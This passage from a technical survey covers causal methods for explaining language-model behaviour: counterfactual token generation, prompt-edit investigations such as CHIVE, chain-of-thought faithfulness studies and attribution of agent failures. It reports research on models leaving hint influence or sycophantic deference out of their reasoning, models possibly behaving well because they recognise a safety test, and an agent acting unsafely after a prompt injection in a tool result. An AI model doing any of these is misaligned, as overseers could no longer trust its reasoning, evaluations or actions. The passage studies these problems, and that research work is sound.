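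Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the danger with two features, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1 and each standing for one concept. A second representation stores the same information as Y₁ = X₁ XOR X₂ and Y₂ = X₂. Someone who sets Y₁ to 0 to switch off the first concept instead makes it copy the second, because Y₁ = 0 means X₁ = X₂. Under the theorem, an intervention keeps its meaning once features are linked to concepts, but Zaghw and colleagues assume that link and do not say how to find it. Their experiment uses small autoencoders on synthetic data.

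### Who chooses the variables

*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* takes this difficulty further, arguing that causal inference starts from a set of well-defined variables and provides no way to check whether the set is the right one. The essay borrows an example from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán. The question "Does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how, and over what period, a person's weight would change, and each specification gives a different causal question. The claim "This attention head causes the model to be truthful" is similarly indefinite until people decide what truthfulness includes, and that decision cannot be derived from a theorem.

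According to the essay, greater detail does not help either, because a researcher can set one neuron to an exact value and still be wrong about what the neuron stands for. The essay also questions causal representation learning, the field from which Joshi and colleagues hope to obtain well-defined variables. Researchers in that field prove that a method recovers certain variables if the data meet certain conditions, but they have to assert the conditions before they see any data. Joshi and colleagues see a benefit in stating the conditions, as they do in their reply to the pragmatists. Both sides accept that the assumptions come from people, but they disagree about how much a formal guarantee adds to them.

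The essay proposes making the subjective step reproducible. Researchers would describe each variable in ordinary language, have a language model judge whether a text shows it, and check a sample of the judgements by hand. They would publish the whole labelling procedure, which the essay describes as more valuable than the code. Someone who disagrees could inspect a hundred examples and refine the description. "Helpfulness" and "helpfulness without increasing the provider's legal liability" would be separate variables, each with its own description.

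The objection is right that the concepts are subjective, but this does not make the results subjective. Two people may disagree about whether a warning followed by instructions is a refusal. Once they adopt a written rule, the effect of a patch on refusals under that rule is a matter of fact, and they can measure it under the other rule too. Their disagreement hardly matters if the effect is large under both rules, but if it appears under only one, the claim depends on the definition.

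### The same probabilities, different counterfactuals

Sampling makes a model's response random even though its logits are deterministic. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time, both before and after a patch. The patch may have no effect on any response, or it may turn every refusal into compliance and every compliant response into a refusal. Repeated sampling gives a refusal rate of about 50% before and after the patch in either case, so it cannot show which is true.

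Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, trace the problem to the last step of text generation. The softmax sets the probability of each token, but many procedures for turning random numbers into tokens give the same probabilities. Questions about association and intervention depend only on the probabilities, while counterfactual questions also depend on the procedure.

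One such procedure is the Gumbel-max method. For each token, the program draws a number u between 0 and 1 and converts it to noise, g = −ln(−ln u), which follows a Gumbel distribution. It adds the noise to the token's logit and outputs the token with the highest total. The program outputs each token with exactly its softmax probability.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* by Chatzi and colleagues (2024) gives an example in which the model originally assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two tokens, A and B, and the program draws A. The table extends this example with particular noise values and a second edit to the prompt. It uses the logarithms of the probabilities as logits, but this does not affect which total is highest.

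| Prompt | Probabilities of A and B | Total for A (noise 0.20) | Total for B (noise 0.50) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 and 0.4 | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 | A |
| First edit | 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.20 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.50 = −0.70 | A |
| Second edit | 0.3 and 0.7 | −1.20 + 0.20 = −1.00 | −0.36 + 0.50 = 0.14 | B |

If the program has saved its noise values, the counterfactual has a single answer. *Gumbel Machine (2026)*, a study of generating altered versions of student writing, saves these values, changes the model's input, and applies the same values to the new logits.

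Without the saved noise, the researcher knows only that the noise made A win. After the first edit, A must still win, because its total has risen and B's has fallen. After the second edit, A wins half the time. With two tokens, the Gumbel-max method is equivalent to drawing one number U between 0 and 1 and choosing A whenever U is below A's probability. Since the program originally chose A, U was below 0.6. For A to win again, U must be below 0.3, which is half of the range from 0 to 0.6.

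Other procedures give the same token probabilities but different answers:

| Procedure | Chance that A stays A after the first edit | Chance that A stays A after the second edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, same noise | 100% | 50% |
| New random number after the edit | 70% | 30% |
| Same U, but after the edit the program chooses A when U is above 1 minus A's probability | 50% | 0% |

The probabilities alone limit the first answer to 50–100% and the second to 0–50%. Gumbel-max gives the highest value in each range, and the last procedure gives the lowest.

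With more than two outcomes, the counterfactual can depend even on the order in which a program lists the outcomes. Oberst and Sontag consider four outcomes with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, which an intervention changes to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A program lays the outcomes end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one where U falls. Suppose it picked outcome 2 before the intervention. The counterfactual outcome is 3 if the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, but 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Outcome 3 is a strange answer, since the intervention made it less likely and left the probability of outcome 2 unchanged.

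Oberst and Sontag rule out such cases with counterfactual stability, which allows the outcome to change only to one that the intervention has made more likely relative to the original. Gumbel-max satisfies this condition. In their example, outcome 2 would stay the same with a probability of about 77% and would otherwise become 4, never 3. They say that data cannot test assumptions of this kind, so people have to judge them by whether the results make causal sense.

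Ravfogel and colleagues also present Gumbel noise as a choice. If a program adds independent noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total, the noise has to be Gumbel for the result to match the softmax. They mention that other designs are possible and defend this one by its long use in research on human choices. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents (2025)* points out that this method always raises the probability of the token that the model produced. In the second edit above, A has a 30% chance in a fresh run but a 50% chance in the counterfactual. Someone who asked whether a model would still have refused could therefore find refusal more persistent than it is in fresh runs, partly because of the method.

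An engineer who knows the real sampling procedure and has kept the random numbers can compute what the program would have produced with the change. But that output may depend on arbitrary details, such as the order of the tokens in the vocabulary. For many purposes it is safer to compare how often the model refuses with and without the change, because those rates don't depend on the procedure.

Holding the noise fixed still helps expose side effects, because any difference between two texts with the same noise comes from the intervention. Ravfogel and colleagues inferred the noise behind existing texts from GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, then regenerated the texts with that noise after various changes to the models. Interventions aimed at gender also altered completions unrelated to gender.

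### Two audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers from 2021 to 2026 to measure how often published work claims more than its evidence supports. For each claim, Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, recorded the rung of the causal ladder that the method could reach and the rung that the wording suggested. The wording was stronger than the method in 53.5% of the 185 claims they could score (95% confidence interval roughly 44 to 63%). Most of these claims overreached by one rung, typically by reporting that a patching experiment had found "the circuit".

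This figure depends heavily on how one reads ordinary words. Leaving out 12 cases that rested only on conventional phrasing lowers it to 47%. When seven language models classified the same claims with a fixed prompt, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, and the models' agreement about the wording fell below the threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The audit treated "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while the checklist at the end of the same paper lists it as a claim about association. The audit also scored hedged statements such as "may encode" as unhedged. Joshi and colleagues say that the result measures the risk of misreading and should not count as evidence that the findings are wrong. "About half" is a fair but rough summary of that risk.

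In the first of Lin and Liu's two audits, one coder searched the main text of ten papers, chosen to cover four types of method, for stated assumptions. None had a section dedicated to identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five used a score, such as faithfulness or an ablation effect, to support a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions the claim needed. Three partly separated them, and the other two, both critiques of existing methods, did so fully.

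The second audit covered 30 papers and used two coders, who again found no dedicated section. But they worked from titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the main text has such a section. Lin and Liu treat the absence of these sections as their most robust finding, but for these 30 papers it shows only that the coders found no mention of one in the abstracts. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an argument, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the coders. The ten papers they searched in full are better evidence, but these were hand-picked and cannot show how common the practice is.

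Lin and Liu propose that any paper making a causal claim should say so in the abstract and name the strategy that supports it. The main text would number the assumptions, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible refuting observation for each important one, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. They recognise that authors might fill such a section with standard phrases, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions specific to the experiment. For the refusal claim, a reader could work out which experiment to run next from "we assume that no other direction in layer 12 restores refusal once we have fixed h", but not from "we assume that the intervention is valid".

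## Testing an explanation by editing the prompt

If an explanation names something in the prompt as the cause of a model's behaviour, anyone who can send prompts to the model can test it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Derive a prediction. If the parameter names caused Gemma's mistake about randomNum, other names should make the mistake rarer. Before running anything, the tester fixes a yes/no question that someone can answer from a single response, such as "Does the response give the wrong range?"
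2. Make an edit that changes the supposed cause and nothing else.
3. Add control edits. Some should leave the behaviour alone if the explanation is right, and others should change it if a rival explanation is right.
4. Sample many responses to each version of the prompt, at the same settings.
5. Compare how often the behaviour occurs.

The fourth step is necessary because each response is a random draw. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the same point about models' explanations of themselves, which can vary between runs along with the answers, so a single run provides little evidence.

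### Why Gemma misread randomNum

Karvonen and colleagues found that renaming the parameters reduced the number of responses with mistakes from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30.

The usual textbook margin of error is unreliable for samples this small and rates this close to 0 or 100%. A Wilson interval, which contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count, works better. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 70.3% to 94.7% for 26 of 30, and from 0.6% to 16.7% for 1 of 30. Newcombe's method combines the two. If p₁ is the first rate, with limits l₁ and u₁, and p₂ is the second rate, with limits l₂ and u₂, then the difference d = p₁ − p₂ has the limits

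d − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²) and d + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²).

Here they come to 62 and 92 points, so even the lower limit is a large effect.

The edit shows that renaming the parameters prevents most of the mistakes, but leaves several explanations of why. One of the two names might have been enough to mislead Gemma. Or perhaps any descriptive name distracts it from the arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues report further edits that bear on these rivals:

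| Edit | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None (max and min) | 87% |
| Rename both parameters to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Rename them to multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Rename them to range and offset | 20% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% |
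| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |

The mistake is common only with pairs of names that suggest an upper and a lower limit. It is rare with either name alone, or with descriptive names such as "multiplier". The surrounding code doesn't seem to matter, since the mistake was about as frequent without it.

These edits don't rule out that Gemma may be recalling a familiar function instead of working out what this one does. Programmers often write a small function that takes a minimum and a maximum and returns a random number between them. The result for "upper" and "lower" counts somewhat against this explanation, because Gemma still made many mistakes with those names, which are less typical of that function. A better test would keep max and min but put them in an unfamiliar function, for example one that multiplies a sensor reading between 0 and 1 by max and then adds min. If the names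 are enough to mislead Gemma, it should still give max as the upper limit, but if it was recalling the familiar function, it should rarely make that mistake.

The last row of the table covers the hypothesis that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs in order to stay helpful. The investigation lists it as "refuted" because the mistake persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. But asking for bugs halved the number of mistakes, from 26 to 13, and the interval for that drop is 19 to 61 points. At most, the result refutes the claim that this reluctance is the main cause. The drop is only weak evidence that reluctance plays any part, since asking for bugs may simply make the model check the arithmetic more carefully.

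The yes/no question can also give misleading results. In this investigation, a response that never mentioned the range counted as free of the mistake, so an edit that made Gemma say less would have seemed to make it more accurate unless someone also read the responses.

### Running such investigations by the thousand

Karvonen and colleagues found the randomNum case with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline in which language models look for odd behaviour in other models and investigate it. To build the evaluation data, it worked as follows:

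1. The target model responds 30 times to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is on a scale from 1 to 5. It passes on cases that score at least 3, provided that the behaviour occurs in at least 30% of responses. It also writes the yes/no question, which then stays fixed.
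3. An agent running on the same model tries about 10 to 15 edits. After each edit, the target model responds another 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes/no question for every response.
4. A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. Only investigations with an average of at least 8 over five judgements go into the evaluation data.

One investigation costs about $1.90. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured results of the edits rather than the written explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn the results into claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard claims in between.

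The gap partly guards against sampling noise. By the method above, a drop from 20 responses to 5, exactly 50 points, has an interval of about 25 to 67 points. A claim whose edit produced a drop from 17 to 13 would count as false, but that result is compatible with a real drop of up to 36 points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore had an agent repeat each edit from a short description of it, and kept the claims that reproduced, roughly 90% of them. Two other filters removed claims about vague causes and claims whose edits changed more than one thing. For Gemma-3-27B, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained after filtering and balancing the numbers of true and false claims.

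The researchers used these claims to test whether tools that read activations help predict the effect of an edit. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw the conversation and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also query one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words; or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The table gives the AUROC for the claims about Gemma.

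| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for the full set of claims, before filtering.

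The predictors did use the tools, and in one case this led to a wrong answer. Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. Descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a well-known name and that changing the default would make no difference. But changing the default stopped Gemma from choosing "xqc". The predictor had answered correctly without the descriptions.

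As in this example, the tools' output usually included both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but seldom how the two were connected. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. The predictor had to infer causes from concepts that appeared near each other, just as an observer who only recorded the toy network's activity would have to guess which unit drove the output.

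Even so, the experiment did not compare correlational tools with interventional ones. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because a predictor with those methods could approximate the experiment it was meant to predict. They also don't know how well a perfect tool could have done, since some results may be unpredictable without running the edit. Other researchers have found the same kinds of tools useful on models trained to hide a peculiar habit. According to Karvonen and colleagues, investigators can spot the concept that such training often leaves in the activations, because it has no source in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt already.

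Defenders of these tools often say that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases is a small sample, but the results suggest that when a behaviour is already known, deciding between hypotheses is often harder than coming up with them. Researchers can decide between them directly by editing the prompt.

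### The smallest change that would flip a decision

The randomNum investigation tests a supposed cause. One can also start from an outcome and look for a change that would have produced a different one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes explaining automated decisions to people in this way. In its example, an applicant hears that a bank refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan had her income been £45,000. The explanation lists the variables that would have to change and the values they would need, with everything else held constant. Ideally, the change is as small as possible.

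Someone with access to the system can easily test such an explanation by entering an income of £45,000 and seeing whether the decision changes. The explanation doesn't require an account of the system's internal logic or knowledge of how income affects anything outside the system.

But many such explanations can be true of the same decision. Suppose the bank adds the applicant's income in thousands of pounds to three times her years in her current job, and offers the loan if the total is at least 45. She earns £30,000 and has just started her job, so her total is 30. She would get the loan with an income of £45,000, with five years in the job, or with £36,000 and three years. Which change is smallest depends on how one compares £1,000 with a year of work. And testing an income of £45,000 cannot identify the bank's rule, because a bank that considered only income could also refuse her at £30,000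 and offer her the loan at £45,000.

Wachter and colleagues accept that there are many explanations, and suggest giving people several that are relevant to them. This may be more useful than the single smallest change to an applicant who wants to know what she could do differently. Checking that a change is the smallest is also harder than checking that it works, because it requires showing that no smaller change would flip the decision.

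Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, made this check possible for language models by using questions with few possible inputs. In one set, the model used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. The other sets concerned house prices and heart disease. Each set had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs, and the researchers recorded the model's decision on every one. They then asked the model to change an input so that the model would have decided differently, and tested the new input in a fresh conversation.

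| | Asked for a change that flips the decision | Asked for the smallest such change |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that flipped the decision (income questions, average of seven models) | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Changes that were exactly the smallest (average over all models and questions) | 2.9% | 14.9% |

When the researchers did not ask for a small change, the models changed far more than necessary. Asked to modify a house so that its own prediction of the price would be above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible house, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to alter their decisions. Unstable decisions do not explain most of these failures. For Llama 3.3 70B on the income questions, 91.4% of the unsuccessful changes also failed under all 50 rewordings of the original question.

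### What models leave out of their reasoning

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. To test this, they often ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model chooses B only when the hint is there, the hint changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) drew wide attention to models that interpret the evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that something else in the prompt seems to have determined.

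Leaving a hint out of an explanation is evidence of unfaithfulness only if the hint affected the answer. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* gave two models descriptions of moral conflicts, with a hint that the person telling the story was in the wrong. Explicit acknowledgements of the hint appeared in at least 113 of 500 responses from a DeepSeek model, but in as few as 4 of 500 from a Gemma model. The hint lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but Gemma's only from 76.2% to 72.6%. Gemma's verdict may often have been the same with or without the hint, and in those cases it would have been accurate to leave the hint out of an explanation of what decided the verdict. Counting unfaithful responses therefore requires knowing which answers the hint changed.

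Hints are also somewhat artificial, and the researcher knows the cause beforehand. Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering, and found unfaithful reasoning about ordinary requests. In one, a user gave the model a list of 14 shows and asked it to pick two and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. The show was first in the list. Moving it to the end, which did not change how popular it was, reduced the number to 4 of 30.

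### Explanations as an aid to prediction

A model's explanation can be incomplete and still be informative. Counterfactual simulatability measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use this measure to reach a more favourable view of self-explanations than the 2025 study, with which they share two authors. They asked 18 models yes/no questions about people described by a handful of features, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar person who differed in one or two features, once without its explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement:

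normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 6 of the 20 possible points, or 30%. The explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. Accuracy itself rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Some explanations were badly wrong. For 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, all five predictors made wrong predictions. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the genders were swapped. Across all models, the average gain was only 6.0% on moral dilemmas like this one, compared with 42.8% on questions about diabetes.

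An explanation might also help because it contains sensible reasoning about the question, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5. A model's own explanations consistently helped more across five families of models, which they take as evidence of privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. But most of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation, and we can learn little from that part about whether the first model can observe its own reasoning.

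Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access by training models on CHIVE's results. They showed a model one of its own conversations, described an edit to the prompt, and trained it to answer whether the edit would change its behaviour. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to almost every such question about planted hints. Afterwards, it correctly identified 82% of the cases in which a user's stated opinion had changed its verdict on a moral conflict, with false alarms in 9% of the others, even though the training data did not target hints. A much larger Qwen model, trained on its own investigations of itself, improved less on these cases, identifying only 11% with no false alarms.

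On new CHIVE claims, both trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations. In a stricter test, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen, then repeated this with data about Llama. If a model had privileged access, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but the two did equally well in both cases. This result is not conclusive, because other researchers found an advantage with the same two models when they used only hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such effects may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear in a wider range of situations.

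### Why the studies disagree

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) obtained very different results from the same training method in two settings. A second model read the first model's chain of thought and predicted how the first model would answer a changed question. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its chain of thought until it led to the right prediction, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten version. In the hint setting, the changed question was the same question without the hint. In the general setting, it was a related question, for example about a different substance or with "most" replaced by "least".

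The improvement was about 35 points with hints and 2 points on general questions. After training, a model sided with a user on whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut. It wrote that it would otherwise have condemned eating it, but was adapting to her opinion. The training made the model disclose that it was deferring, but was not designed to stop it from doing so.

The two figures are on different scales. For general questions, Hase and Potts measure the share of predictions that are correct. For hints, they use the geometric mean of two rates: the share of hint-driven answers that the second model detects, and the share of other answers that it correctly labels as not hint-driven. If it labels all the other answers correctly, detecting 50% instead of 10% of the hint-driven answers raises the score from 32% to 71%. If hints drive 35% of the answers, the same improvement raises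 the share of correct predictions only from 68.5% to 82.5%. Part of the difference between 35 and 2 therefore comes from the choice of measure.

The rest probably reflects the difficulty of the tasks. With a hint, there is one obvious possible cause, and the reader can learn from a single sentence in the chain of thought whether it mattered. The answer to a general question can depend on many things that are missing from the chain of thought. On two of the four general datasets, the predictions improved because the model's answers became easier to predict, and the chains of thought helped no more than before. Training on one kind of task also did not carry over to the other. The method worked much less well for hints against an answer than for hints in favour of one. The score for Qwen3-235B rose from 53% to 57% with hints against an answer and from 34% to 72% with hints in favour.

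How much an explanation helps also depends on what the reader could have predicted without it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and language models as predictors. They edited questions that needed general knowledge in several ways, for example changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" Explanations helped both groups. Among the language models, a weaker predictor gained about 30 points and a stronger one only about 15, because the stronger one was already better at guessing the answers. The ranking of the kinds of edit also changed with the predictor, so results from a single predictor and a single kind of edit might not generalise.

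In Hong and Roth's later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), it mattered a great deal whether the model reasoned before answering or justified its answer afterwards, though it had hardly mattered in the earlier one. The later study used questions about short passages of text, and the changed question was another question about the same passage. A chain of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, while a justification written afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4 points. Quoting the one sentence of the passage that had most influenced the answer, according to a separate method, raised it by 10 to 17 points.

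Much of the help from the chains of thought was not specific to the model that wrote them. Llama's chain of thought raised accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting other models' answers. It apparently conveyed useful facts about the passage, such as that the passage does not mention a certain office. An explanation can therefore score well on this kind of test because it explains the task rather than the model.

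Karvonen and colleagues found that, without training, the two Qwen models' explanations did not help predictors judge the CHIVE claims at all. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. They suggest that the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues may have had more encouraging results because its tasks were different. A description of a patient has only a few features, so an explanation that mentions age and chest pain covers a good part of what could change. CHIVE is designed to find surprising behaviour in long, messy conversations, where the explanation may not mention the feature that the edit changes.

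*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had already found that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the task, which fits these differences. A favourable result on patient records is therefore weak evidence that a model will explain itself reliably when it writes code or gives moral advice. Anyone who wants to rely on its explanations for those tasks has to test them on the same kind of request.

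### When a prompt edit gives the wrong answer

Many edits change more than the tester intended. Deleting "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" removes both an appeal to authority and the only sentence that singles out B. If the model then stops choosing B, either could be the reason. To find out which, the tester could keep the sentence but replace the professor with someone who has no expertise. If the model still chooses B, the professor's authority was not the reason. CHIVE's filter for edits that changed several things removed about a tenth of the claims, some because an edit to a long conversation had accidentally altered something else.

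An edit that changes a single feature may produce a case that would never occur, such as a patient whose medical details contradict each other. The model's response to that case may be weak evidence of how it behaves on real patients. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2026 study by choosing similar people from real data. But these people could differ in two features at once, in which case a change in the model's answer doesn't show which feature caused it. Such comparisons can still measure whether explanations help with prediction, but testing a claim about a single cause requires edits that change only one feature.

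Some behaviour changes with almost any rewording of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose main character's name changed from Sarah to Anna after minor changes to the prompt. A tester who had deleted one sentence might conclude that it had caused the name Sarah. To guard against this, the tester can also paraphrase the prompt in ways that should not affect the name. If the paraphrases change the name as often as the deletion does, there is no reason to single out the deleted sentence as the cause. Karvonen and colleagues filter out such cases, so their main results concern behaviour with fairly stable and concrete causes.

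An edit can also miss a real cause. If a prompt contains two hints in favour of answer B, and either is enough to produce that answer, removing one changes nothing. The tester might wrongly conclude that the removed hint has no influence. Removing both hints, then putting each one back alone, would show that both matter.

The hardest causes to test this way are those that no single part of the prompt contains. For example, developers worry that a model may behave well in a safety test because it has recognised the test, without mentioning this in its response. A tester could make the scenario more realistic, but this also changes its content, and the model might respond differently for that reason. If the edit has no effect, the model may still have recognised the test from some other clue. Adding the sentence "This is a test" shows how the model reacts to being told, which may differ from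 how it acts when it suspects a test without being told.

Karvonen and colleagues think tools that read activations would be most valuable in such cases, because nobody can check the answer with a simple prompt edit. For the same reason, nobody can directly measure how well the tools work there. That the three tools failed on CHIVE's claims is only indirect evidence about these cases, but it is a reason not to trust a tool's account of unspoken suspicion without another test.

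## Finding which step caused an agent's outcome

An agent's run can contain dozens of steps, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. When a run goes wrong, the developer has a log of every step but still has to work out what to fix. Shah's customer-service agent had already decided to pay before it called the refund tool, so adding a warning to the tool's description might come too late to change that decision.

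The cause can also lie in something the agent read. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, collected more than 1,300 agent runs and marked the part of each that was mainly responsible for what the agent did. In their example, an agent takes an unsafe action after a tool returns a result containing an injected instruction. They label the injected text as the root cause and a later step as part of the chain that led to the action. Language models helped produce these labels and people reviewed them, but the labels don't come from rerunning the agents.

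### Judging from the log alone

The easiest way to find the responsible step is to ask a language model to identify it from the log. Who&When, a benchmark for this task, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Each run is labelled with its decisive error, which is the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Shah reports a best accuracy of about 14% for identifying the exact step.

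Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, report higher figures from six language models:

| Method | Shorter runs (8.7 steps on average) | Longer runs (51.6 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log and name a step (average) | 20.8% | 3.7% |
| DCFA (average) | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| DCFA (best model) | 53.2% | 24.1% |

In DCFA, a model first maps which steps depend on which. It then writes corrected versions of the steps and estimates how the run would have ended with only the first few corrected. The 14% figure is out of date, although the best method is still wrong about three times in four on longer runs. None of the six models was newer than GPT-5, so current models may do better.

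DCFA also receives the correct answer to the task, which a developer investigating a new failure may not have. Its counterfactuals are a model's predictions of how the corrected run would go, and the agents are never rerun. The benchmark checks only whether the chosen step matches the label, so whether correcting that step would have made the run succeed remains untested.

### Redrawing one step

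Shah's Causal Agent Replay tests this by running the agent again. It treats a run as a structural causal model:

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y].

The agent's state before step k, sₖ, consists of its instructions, tool descriptions and all messages so far. The language model samples an action aₖ from its policy π(· | sₖ), which gives the probability of each action in that state. The environment then returns a result oₖ. At the end, a developer-supplied function scores the outcome y from 0 to 1.

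The developer can intervene on a step in five ways: sample the action again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to a different model from that point on. The agent then makes its later decisions again. Because those decisions are random, the program repeats the run from that step many times and reports how often the outcome is bad, with a confidence interval.

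Shah assigns blame with the first kind of intervention, which changes only the random draw. To get the contrastive estimate for a step, Shah keeps everything before it, redraws the step, and compares the new outcomes with the real one. Suppose that after looking up the order, the refund agent decides to pay 40% of the time. If it decides to pay, it calls the refund tool 90% of the time, and otherwise it never does. In the real run, it decided to pay and called the tool.

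| First step redrawn | Reruns that end in a refund | Effect (fall from 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 36% | 64 points |
| Decide to refund | 36% | 64 points |
| Call the refund tool | 90% | 10 points |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 points |

Looking up the order seems to matter as much as the decision, but only because redrawing the lookup also redraws the decision after it, so the size of the effect doesn't show which step caused the outcome. Shah solves this with a point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last step where deciding again could still have made the run succeed.

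More reruns can make the rule's answer worse, as these invented numbers show. With 20 reruns from the tool call, we would expect two to end without a refund. A standard 95% bootstrap interval for that effect includes zero, so the rule picks the decision. With 100 reruns and ten ending without a refund, the interval starts at about 5 points, so the rule picks the tool call. That answer is worse because the decision raised the chance of a refund from 36% to 90%, while the tool call raised it only from 90% to 100%. A developer could avoid this by requiring a minimum effect or by comparing neighbouring rows.

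### Steps that act together

Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes. For these, Shah uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a total among the members of a group. The program puts the steps in a random order and, one at a time, holds each to what the agent did in the real run, while redrawing the steps not yet held. Each time, it records how much this raised the chance of a bad outcome. A step's Shapley value is the average of these increases over many orders.

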